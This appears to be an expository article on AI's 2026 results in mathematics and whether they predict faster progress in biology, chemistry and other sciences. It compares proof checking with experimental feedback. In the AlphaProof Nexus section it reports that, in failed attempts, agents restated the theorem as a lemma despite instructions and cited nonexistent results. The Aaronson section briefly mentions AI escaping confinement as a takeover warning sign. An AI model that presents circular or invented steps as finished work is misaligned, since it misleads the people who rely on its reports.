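# Whether AI's advances in mathematics predict faster progress in other sciences, and the historical comparisons made for them

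## What AI has done in mathematics and what is predicted from it

In 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems settled some of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Many people concluded from this that biology, medicine, chemistry and engineering should soon move faster too. Both supporters and doubters of this conclusion often argue from history, comparing the present with the invention of proof, the arrival of computers or the Human Genome Project.

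### Open problems, proofs and Lean

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of open problems, which are precisely stated questions that nobody has yet answered. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number can grow only slightly faster than n. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have some reason to believe but have not proved. Settling one requires either a proof, which is a chain of steps from accepted axioms and known theorems that covers every case, or a disproof, for which one counterexample is enough. Erdős's conjecture turned out to be false. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced on May 20, 2026 that one of its internal models had found a counterexample.

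Checking many cases of a conjecture does not prove it. Pagel notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that computers had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for its first 12 trillion relevant cases, but the problem was still open.

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, and they can miss errors. A formal proof is written in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. Many of the recent AI proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language and proof-checker that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. The author first writes the statement, defining every term, and then builds the argument. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay from a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, observes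 that the correctness of such a proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. Someone must still confirm that the statement in Lean means the same thing as the question mathematicians asked, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* mentions.

Anthropic's model Claude translated the existing human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a formal proof in Lean in 11 days. A community of mathematicians had been working on the same task since 2024. Claude produced 13 million lines of code, with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

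In that job Claude worked as an agent, an AI model that carries out a long task by itself using tools such as a search engine or a programming environment, often alongside copies of itself. Pagel compares a group of agents to a research team. The agents start from published work, choose an approach and divide the problem into smaller statements, which they work on separately and often at the same time. Some agents supervise others and stop unproductive attempts. A human mathematician frames the question and guides the work.

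### The record of 2026

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so the result left it unclear whether AI would matter for research.

First Proof, an independent test, addresses that doubt. Working mathematicians from many fields contribute ten research-level problems per batch. Each contributor already knows the solution but has never posted it online, so a model cannot have seen it in training or look it up. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI stresses that the problems in the first round, held in February, need complete arguments in specialised areas and that only experts can judge whether an attempt succeeds. AI systems solved more than half of those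 problems within the week allowed. For the next batch, the organisers ran four AI systems built on models publicly available by May 28, 2026, and had experts referee the results for correctness and quality of writing. Tao reports that for seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that the referees judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

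The score of seven out of ten on First Proof is more informative than most results in this field because First Proof fixes the problems beforehand and counts the failures. Tao complains that companies announce successes but not failures, and that they often leave out how many attempts they made, how much human help the model had and what the computing cost. One limit of First Proof is that a human had already solved every problem in it.

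**Navier–Stokes.** The larger results concern problems that nobody had solved. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these the Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to moving fluids and are used in aircraft design and weather forecasting. It asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, under these equations, reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time. OpenAI answered yes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, dated September 8, 2026, and published both a written proof and a Lean version.

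According to the company, its researchers heard a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems, and on September 1 they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. A and B state that the motion always stays smooth, while C and D state that it can break down. The researchers gave these versions to separate groups. They also assigned easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these, a corresponding question for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the new result, and passed useful insights between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached a proof of C and D about 88 hours after the first agents had started, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to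 write and check the Lean version.

C and D allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid, whereas A and B assume that there is none. OpenAI's result therefore met the terms of the official problem but left the case without a force open. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on November 20. Pagel explains that the fluid in their solution breaks down without an outside force.

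Reports of the September cost differ by a factor of two or more. OpenAI executives spoke of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), while others give $15 million. The larger figure probably covers more work. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated $15 million by pricing the 300 billion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's agents produced across all the problems they attempted at GPT-6 Astra's public rate of $50 per million. The Navier–Stokes work used only about 130 billion of those tokens, which makes $6.5 million at the same rate. These numbers are rough, because nobody outside the company knows what the internal model costs to run, but they are compatible.

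The agents built on work by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the general method of stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions so that the sum blows up. The two mathematicians had not found a way to keep the outside force smooth, and Quanta Magazine credits both AI-assisted teams with that step.

On October 6, OpenAI published further results from the same internal model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, an average of about two per family. Williams gives 706 results, which matches neither figure and is presumably another count of the papers. The number of families is the better measure of how much the model solved, and it compares with the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model.

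*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's assessment, 63% of the 372 families solve their problem fully and another 27% settle special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or around 6% of the problems attempted. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the families. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, a rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. About a fifth of the results were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs, which are usually harder to find.

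The 6% success rate was well below First Proof's seven in ten, but no human had solved any of the 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof, a month earlier, had cost thousands of times as much. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

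The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and a known formula estimates how many lie below any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function that encodes the primes, now called the zeta function, and conjectured that all of its "non-trivial" zeros lie on a single line. If they do, the estimate is about as accurate as it could be (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

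In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but found a related new result. On November 20, Alpöge published a proof he had found with Claude, consisting of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Williams reckons that is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. No human has read the whole proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its library, endorsed it on November 21.

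**Exotic spheres.** In six papers dated December 4, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman's 2003 proof was of the original Poincaré conjecture, a different question. Topologists can match two spaces loosely, requiring only continuity, or strictly, also forbidding creases. The smooth conjecture states that any space that loosely matches the four-dimensional sphere also matches it strictly. A single exception, called an exotic sphere, disproves the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) distinguishes what Lean accepted, a single exotic sphere, from the papers' wider result that there are infinitely many.

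OpenAI gave two arguments against the smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture. One uses mathematical objects called monopoles and has a Lean proof. The other follows a programme that Kim Morrison had developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. The day after the papers appeared, Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, noted that the second argument had no Lean proof yet, posted a plan for writing one, and invited readers to use their own AIs to work on the gaps.

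The number of famous problems solved in 2026 depends on the list used. Pagel, using Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems, counts about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. But the 13 include a candidate theory of quantum gravity, a physics proposal that proof alone cannot settle. Leech and colleagues find that the October release covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI models. Neither list is authoritative. The laboratories' own statements of what they proved are a safer guide, and by those the year is still remarkable.

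### Three claims inside one prediction

Axios wrote in *AI is changing math* (2026) that AI's growing ability in mathematics "could accelerate discoveries in medicine, engineering and other math-dependent fields." OpenAI also treats mathematics as a gauge of progress in other fields. It said in its October announcement that it tests internal models on mathematics and other sciences to build tools for those fields sooner.

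"Could accelerate" covers at least three claims, and supporters of the prediction often defend one of them while critics attack another.

One claim is that an AI skilled at mathematics will also be skilled at other sciences. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, for instance, argues that the methods behind the mathematical results are general. This appears to have some support. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported in May that many of the advances had come from general-purpose language models without special mathematical training.

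Another claim is that the new mathematics itself helps the sciences, because physicists, engineers or programmers can use the theorems AI has proved.

The boldest claim is that other fields will speed up by about as much as mathematics did, or more. If Pagel's count is taken at face value, the rate at which famous problems are solved rose more than fourfold in one year. Forecasts such as the one that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made for biology depend on this claim.

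An AI's mathematical skill can carry over to other sciences even if the theorems it proves are of no use there. Quanta Magazine points out that the Navier–Stokes result has no immediate practical consequences, since real fluids consist of molecules and the equations treat them as infinitely divisible. The Riemann hypothesis is similar, because almost nobody thought it false and mathematicians had already spent a century working out what would follow if it were true. A chemist gains nothing directly from either proof, but the model that found the Navier–Stokes proof might still be very useful to that chemist, since it could read the literature and spot the flaw in a planned experiment.

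AI's theorems can help other sciences even if its mathematical skill doesn't carry over to them. Pagel mentions an OpenAI result from November that determines exactly how fast the work of multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) must grow as the matrices get larger. Programs throughout science spend much of their time on such multiplications. If someone turned the proof into a faster method for the sizes people actually use, climate modellers and drug designers would benefit even if the AI knew no climate science or pharmacology. That is far from certain, because results of this kind describe growth as matrices become arbitrarily large and often yield nothing practical.

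Both of these could be true even if the claim about size is false. An AI might use new mathematics to propose better drug candidates than any human team. The candidates would still have to be tested in cells, then animals, then patients, who would take as long to get better as they did before. Medicine would gain, perhaps a good deal, but its progress would still look nothing like that of mathematics in the autumn of 2026.

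The claim about size could be right by itself, though that would be odder. Companies might train separate systems on biological data, or build robotic laboratories, and so speed up biology as much as language models sped up mathematics. The speed-up in mathematics would then have correctly predicted the one in biology, although no skill or theorem had passed from one field to the other. Money and computing power would have caused both.

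The claims are independent, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest. Researchers can test the claim about skill by giving the models problems from other sciences, and the claim about theorems by studying how mathematics has reached the sciences before and how long it took. To test the claim about size, they need to measure what takes up the time in a field, a measurement that has little to do with AI.

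### Aaronson's case for changing one's mind

Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), published the week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, makes the best-known argument that these results should shift people's views. Aaronson, a computer scientist who for years counted himself a sceptic about rapid, world-changing AI, addresses his argument to sceptics.

Aaronson recalls people saying twenty years ago that if AI were ever going to take over, there would be warning signs first. AI agents would escape their confinement and hack websites, and then machines would solve major mathematical problems, even the Clay Millennium Problems. That would be the time to panic, and Aaronson says his most conservative colleagues would have agreed. Now that the signs have come, he objects to critics who respond by naming something else AI has not yet done and promising to reconsider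 when it does. He asks whether the news of those few weeks, sent back to 2006, would have looked like the start of a technological singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control. He thinks any honest person would say yes.

This is an argument about consistency, and one can write it as arithmetic. Let W be the view that AI will soon transform most intellectual work, and N the view that it will stay strong in a few narrow areas. When some evidence E arrives, the odds between the two views change as follows:

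*odds of W against N, after = odds before × (probability of E if W) ÷ (probability of E if N)*

In 2006 nearly everybody would have put the last term close to zero, because it was hard to imagine a machine that could settle a Millennium problem but not do much else. Dividing by a number that small overwhelms almost any initial doubt, and under the "no backsies" rule, people can't raise the number afterwards just because they dislike the result.

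The sceptics' recent record supports Aaronson here. Williams reports that after the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

But learning something about how the machines do mathematics is a legitimate reason to revise that last term. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the sceptic of 2006 was wrong about mathematics as a warning sign but may have been right about much else. Aaronson's own post leaves room for this, since he writes that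 the singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed", and that he still unloads the dishwasher himself.

Aaronson asks people to accept what has already happened, "the front-page news", rather than extrapolations. Faster progress in biology is an extrapolation, so his argument doesn't cover it. Someone can accept everything he says about mathematics, and about how badly the sceptics judged the pace, and still not know whether a laboratory will produce results twice as fast in 2028 or hardly faster.

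How well AI's success in mathematics predicts progress in other sciences depends a good deal on the chance that AI would master mathematics while remaining weak elsewhere. Castelvecchi's point about general-purpose models makes that chance look small. The Lean checker makes it look larger, because an agent can use it to find out within hours whether millions of lines of argument are right, and biologists have nothing like it.

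## Why mathematics gave way first

Lean's quick, automatic proof checking explains much of why AI advanced in mathematics before the other sciences. It can't be the whole explanation, because computers could already follow exact rules of proof in the 1950s but fell far short of research mathematics for decades afterwards.

### How a machine finds a proof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus is a good system to follow step by step because *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reports its timings, costs and failures. The user supplies a Lean file that contains a theorem, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" where the proof should be. A general-purpose language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasons about the problem in ordinary language and then edits the file. Lean compiles the file after every turn, and if something fails, the model starts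 its next turn from the error message. If a session ends with a "sorry" still in the file, the model adds a note on what it learned, and a new session starts from that version. The loop continues until no gaps remain or the budget runs out, and no human has to read anything in between.

Erdős problem 125, open since 1996, is an example of this loop. It concerns two sets: the whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem is whether the sums of one number from each set always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers, however far one counts. In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues print, the model spent five minutes on the problem, conjectured that the answer was no, and sketched a proof that relied on four unproved lemmas (smaller statements that serve as steps). It passed them to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind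 system that specialises in Lean proofs. After ten minutes AlphaProof had proved three of them and failed on the fourth, which contained nearly all the difficulty. The model then broke this lemma into smaller parts using a new idea: some powers of 3 lie very close to powers of 4, and near those points the sums leave gaps. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved everything in under three minutes.

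The timed steps add up to about 20 minutes, but that is for one successful session, and most searches fail. The system tried 353 Erdős problems, with up to 3,000 sessions on each, and solved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. In failed attempts, the model often put the whole difficulty into one lemma that merely restated the theorem, even when told not to. It also relied on "established results" that did not exist. A tired human reader might miss either flaw, but Lean reports such proofs as unfinished.

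Researchers who work without a proof checker have to catch errors themselves. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites an earlier DeepMind sweep of Erdős problems in which people graded 200 AI solutions and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct".

Lean's proof checks can also train a model through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and adjusts itself towards whatever earned a reward. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof learned this way. A language model first turned about 1 million ordinary-language problems into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one, losing a point for every step, so that short proofs scored best. This took the equivalent of about 4,000 of Google's AI processors running for 20 days. Mistranslated problems were still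 useful, because they were exact statements that the system could practise on. For the hardest problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof generated variants of each problem and trained on those for two or three days. It solved three of the five problems it attempted.

By 2026 the special training mattered less. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave the nine solved Erdős problems to a stripped-down agent that had only Gemini and Lean. It solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, describes a similarly plain loop of proposing, checking and reflecting that settled eight of 236 open problems. Across all the tests, one successful proof took 95 hours and one went through 1,123 rounds of reflection. The Meta group also found that the quality of the feedback can matter more than the choice of model. On 100 competition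 problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in another group's loop but better in h1 at the same budget, because h1 let it use Lean more efficiently.

### What mathematics supplies and what it lacks

The loop needs exact rules, a cheap check and many practice problems, and mathematics has all three. Checking is now very cheap. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that completes Lean proofs with a freely available Chinese model. The service proved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a hard undergraduate contest, at an average cost of $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts.

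Mathematics also has an unusually complete written record. In September 2026, scientists at the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai discussed why mathematics had gone first. Ying Kejun, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, said that mathematical symbols can represent their subject almost completely, whereas natural scientists depend on what they can measure (Ji Jingjie 季敬杰, 2026, *当数学堡垒被攻克，其他学科能否迎来AI突破时刻？*). A published proof contains the mathematics it is about, so a model that has read the mathematical literature has seen nearly all of mathematics, apart from the failed attempts that people never wrote up.

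Lean can't show whether a question is worth asking. Hubert and colleagues leave mathematical taste and the building of new theories as open problems for AI. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey that Tao co-wrote, add that a checked proof doesn't show that the result is new. Mismatches between the Lean statement and the intended question are also common. Moalla and colleagues' system "disproved" the original Poincaré conjecture, which Perelman had long since proved, because the Lean version in a public collection was missing a condition. The AlphaProof Nexus agent solved a problem posed by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that when an AI first solved an Erdős problem by itself, in January 2026, the wording on the website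 was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had intended.

Mathematics has no automatic way to judge which questions are good, and neither does any other science. The companies could move so fast in 2026 without one partly because mathematicians had spent a century or more compiling lists of precisely stated questions that they already cared about. The website for Erdős's problems alone holds over 1,200. It is unclear how much comparable material exists in, say, cell biology, but few of its open questions are posed so that a yes or no would settle them.

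### Counting the feedback cycles

Fields differ in how quickly they can check results. In EUREKA, a typical call to Lean takes 26 seconds and can test up to 32 candidate steps at once. At that rate, one checker running without a break could process about 1.2 million calls a year.

The real loop is slower because the model also needs time to run between checks. Ganguly and colleagues found that the model takes 86% of the running time and Lean only 9%. If 26 seconds of checking is about 9% of a cycle, a full cycle takes roughly five minutes, which allows about 100,000 a year.

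For chemistry, *The Verifier and Nature*, an essay on what it takes to check a claim in different sciences, gives a waiting time of up to an hour per reaction in automated laboratories. A robot running hour-long reactions around the clock, with no time lost to loading or measuring, would complete about 8,800 a year. Mouse experiments vary widely in length. The table's three-month figure is an assumption, and it is short for many questions, because a study of ageing can last as long as the animals live, which is two years or more.

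| Kind of check | One cycle | Cycles per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lean check alone | 26 seconds | 1.2 million |
| Lean check plus the model's thinking | about 5 minutes | about 100,000 |
| Reaction in an automated laboratory | up to 1 hour | about 8,800 |
| Mouse experiment (assumed length) | 3 months | 4 |

On this measure, mathematics differs from fast chemistry by a factor of only about 12, but from mouse experiments by a factor of about 25,000. The automated chemistry laboratory is therefore much closer to Lean than to mouse experiments, so "mathematics versus the empirical sciences" is a poor way to divide the fields.

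Laboratories can run many experiments at once, and a thousand mice give more information than one. But researchers can't use the result of one experiment to design the next until the first has finished, and the proof loop depends on such successive rounds. If a biologist needed 1,123 rounds, as h1 did for one of its proofs, and each took three months, the work would last about 280 years. At an hour a round, it would take 47 days.

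The counts also don't measure the quality of each answer. Zhang Linfeng, who founded the Chinese company DP Technology, told the Pujiang forum that the feedback AI gets from the physical world falls short in scale, efficiency and quality. An error message from Lean points to the step that failed. A disappointing result in mice could mean that the hypothesis was wrong, the dose was too low, or the strain was unusual, and finding out which takes more experiments. Zhang would like a formal language that does for scientific reasoning what Lean does for mathematics, but he concedes that scientific inference relies mostly on probability and seldom on strict deduction.

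### The comparison with chess

The astrophysicist Adam Frank thinks AI's results in mathematics have limited implications for other sciences. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) argues that mathematics follows formal rules much as chess does, so it "was always going to be susceptible" to machines that apply rules step by step. Other sciences, he says, deal with a messy physical world in which researchers often have to see something before they know there is anything to explain.

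Lu Pinyan, a computer scientist at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, similarly argued at the Pujiang forum that once someone has formalised a problem, finding the proof is a search through a space with fixed rules, and computers search far better than people do. But he pointed out that AI beats every human at Go without having found perfect play, and he doubts that brute force will soon settle the hardest problems, such as P versus NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve).

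The comparison is fair as a description of the training method. Hubert and colleagues modelled AlphaProof on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

Fixed rules are not enough to explain why mathematics gave way to AI. Jiang and colleagues recall that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic in 1956, and that in 1965 John Alan Robinson found a method that can prove any valid statement of first-order logic (a standard formal language), given unlimited time. The rules of proof were therefore as fixed as the rules of chess, and computers could follow both. Yet a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, almost 30 years before mathematics gave way.

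Writing a proof differs from playing chess mainly in the number of options. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a person writing a proof can introduce any object or lemma at any point, so there is no list of moves to search through. The machines needed a way to pick out the steps worth trying, and they learned this largely from what mathematicians had written.

Chess also has no open-ended questions, since every game begins from the same position and the only question is who wins. Hubert and colleagues had to produce their 80 million statements partly because mathematics has no single starting position from which a program could reach everything else by playing against itself.

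Some of the proofs found in 2026 also required the machine to invent something. In 1970 Erdős and András Sárközy asked for an infinite set of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger ones, and which still doesn't thin out too quickly. The Nexus agent built such a set out of separate blocks of numbers, each lying far beyond the last. In another case the user left the learning-rate schedule of an optimisation algorithm blank, and the agent found a new schedule and proved that it makes the algorithm converge faster. Novelty alone doesn't prove much, since chess programs also play moves that astonish grandmasters. Those moves matter only within chess, though, while other researchers have already extended the optimisation result. Both proofs used familiar ingredients, and neither founded a new theory.

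None of this affects Frank's better argument, which doesn't depend on chess. Scientists have to experiment, and experiments are slow. The cycle counts support him, and so does fundamental physics, which shows that formal rules don't help much when nobody can run the check. The field is about as mathematical as a science can be, but, as *The Verifier and Nature* points out, physicists have plenty of candidate theories at the deepest level and no instrument that reaches the energies needed to test them.

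But the slowness of experiments alone doesn't establish Frank's conclusion. Unlike a chess program, which can only play chess, the models behind Nexus and h1 are general-purpose, so their skill might still carry over to other sciences.

### The prediction that AI would do better outside mathematics

Mathematics was not an obvious first field to give way to AI, and many specialists didn't see it coming. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* judged AI "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". Early in 2026, Himanshu Singh went further in *The Epistemological Asymmetry of Artificial Intelligence across Science and Mathematics*, giving a reason why AI should do better in the empirical sciences than in mathematics.

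Singh's argument starts from the feedback available in each field. An experimental scientist can measure how far off a prediction is, and a search program can use those errors to improve a little at a time. A proof is either valid or invalid. Valid proofs are a tiny fraction of all possible strings of symbols, and there is no way to tell from an invalid proof how close it came. Checking a proof is easy but finding one is very hard, so Singh expected the search to be the obstacle.

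The premises are mostly sound, but the conclusion was wrong, partly because a trained model guides the search. Valid proofs are rare among all possible strings, but much less rare among the strings that a well-trained model produces. Hubert and colleagues found that by the end of its training AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search attempts, a rate that earlier versions couldn't reach with vastly more.

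Proof checking also gives partial feedback. A proof breaks into lemmas that can be checked separately, so a model can learn that three of its four steps hold and put all its effort into the fourth, as happened with Erdős problem 125. AlphaProof also learned to estimate how many steps remain in an unfinished proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues went further and created a graded measure of progress. In the full version of Nexus, a cheaper model compares unfinished proofs and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess, and the search favours the promising ones. The ratings were not essential, since the agent without them solved the same nine problems.

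Singh's comparison also leaves out how long each result takes. A graded signal helps a search only if the search can take many steps, and a laboratory that works with mice may get four a year. A yes or no every few minutes can help more than a detailed measurement every few months.

The method works because proofs are much easier to check than to find, a gap that Singh treated as the obstacle. When checking takes almost no effort, a machine can be useful even if most of its attempts fail. Nexus failed on 97% of the Erdős problems it tried and still produced nine proofs that needed no referee to confirm their logic. Singh's paper had already recommended systems that combine free generation with strict symbolic checking, which fairly describes both Nexus and h1.

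## Whether skill at proofs carries over to other sciences

The general-purpose models that prove theorems also answer questions about chemistry and biology. OpenAI's researchers have explained why they expect progress in proving theorems to improve the models' answers in those sciences.

### The case OpenAI's researchers make

Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, two former mathematics professors now at OpenAI, set out the argument in OpenAI Podcast's *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, released in April 2026. Bubeck starts from what a proof demands. A hard problem can take weeks of thought, and one wrong step ruins everything built on it. A model that succeeds must therefore have learned to notice its own mistakes and correct them. Bubeck hopes this ability will carry over to other fields, and says that schools teach people mathematics for the same reason. (Psychologists have disputed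 that claim about people for more than a century.)

If a model gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time, and a single error makes the whole argument wrong, then a 100-step argument will be right about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step argument almost never. At 99.9% per step, the 1,000-step argument will be right about 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore allows arguments ten times as long with the same chance of being right, which should help in any field that relies on long arguments.

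Skill at proofs helps less when the premises are uncertain. If a biologist's argument has five steps, each resting on a separate published finding with an 80% chance of being true, all five findings will be true only about a third of the time. Even flawless reasoning can't raise those odds without better evidence.

Bubeck's other reason is OpenAI's training, which he says applies the same techniques to everything and does nothing very special for mathematics. He says progress appears first in mathematics because everyone agrees on what the question is and whether the answer is right. He has "full expectation" that the other sciences will follow.

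The 2025 Olympiad result gives some support to the idea that skill at proofs carries over to other sciences. *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, credits the result to general-purpose techniques for thinking longer and for handling tasks whose answers are hard to verify. In about a year, the time models could usefully spend reasoning about mathematics had grown from a tenth of a minute to roughly 100 minutes. Training that depended entirely on Lean would be no use to biologists, so a method that doesn't need Lean should apply more widely. But the hard-to-verify answers here were written proofs, which an expert can grade by reading, and finding out whether a drug works is much harder.

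Bubeck and Ryu also describe a benefit that doesn't depend on skill at proofs carrying over to other sciences. Ryu thinks that physicists and chemists who use advanced mathematics without inventing any can already have ChatGPT do that part of their work, as long as they check the answers.

Bubeck recalls a debate about 18 months before the podcast at which some 80% of the mathematicians in the room thought that scaling up language models would never resolve major open problems. He says models were beginning to do research-level mathematics eight months later. He now expects that within a year or two models could do nearly everything human researchers do. The mathematicians' mistake is a good reason not to dismiss his forecast, but it concerned only mathematics, and he himself says that real breakthroughs in biology require work with the laboratory.

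### Theoretical computer science

Theoretical computer scientists prove theorems about how much time and memory computations need. Their field is essentially mathematics, so skill at proofs should carry over to it more easily than to other sciences.

A classic problem in computer science is the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, as when a company lays cable between towns. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have had a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links, but it relies on random choices. Nobody knew whether a method without randomness could do as well until November 23, 2026, when Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one that does. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost*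 (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, cited their result before the end of the month. Two AI models helped to write that paper, and its results come with files in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

People contributed more to an August result on quantum complexity in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It solved a favourite problem of the computer scientist Henry Yuen, in which two players who can't talk to each other but share entangled quantum particles answer a referee's questions. The problem asks how fast their chance of winning every round shrinks as the referee plays more rounds at once, if they sometimes lose a single round. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls spending years on such questions as a student. In 2016 he proved that the chance shrinks at a polynomial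 rate, roughly like one divided by a power of the number of rounds. He left open whether it shrinks exponentially, like the chance of an unbroken run of heads. OpenAI's proof that it does builds on Yuen's paper.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical rules, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. Trying every combination of values for *n* variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods need fewer, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some fixed number δ above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. Hundreds of later results assume this hypothesis.

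The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm can decide in less than exponential time whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution, is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that counts all the solutions in less than exponential time, which also settles whether any exist. Anthropic published a separate disproof a day later. Both companies supplied Lean proofs, and *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (Alkan, 2026) describes what happened next. Volunteers reran both proofs under independent checkers. Neither company had formalised the step from its own model of a computer to the standard one, so outside researchers did so between November 2 and 5. Meanwhile, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams were organising a public examination of whether the formal definitions match the textbook hypothesis, which was unfinished as of November 7.

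Impagliazzo called the result a shock, because most researchers had expected stricter versions of the hypothesis to be disproved first. The result has no practical use, since by outside estimates the new method outperforms older ones only on problems with more than about 10^2,389 variables, which no computer could store.

In August, before the last two of these results, Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* called 2026 "pretty clearly the last year" of research in mathematics and theoretical computer science in its familiar style. Skill at proofs carried over almost completely to theoretical computer science. That is weak evidence about chemistry, because results about algorithms are also theorems that Lean can check.

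### Theoretical physics

Physics is a better test, since its theories are supposed to describe nature. OpenAI has published at least two kinds of result there.

The smaller one concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. To predict how likely gluons are to interact in a particular way, physicists calculate a quantity called a scattering amplitude. According to OpenAI, textbook arguments gave an amplitude of zero when a single gluon has the opposite spin orientation from all the others, so physicists had largely ignored that arrangement. Early in 2026, OpenAI and a group of physicists showed that the amplitude is not always zero.

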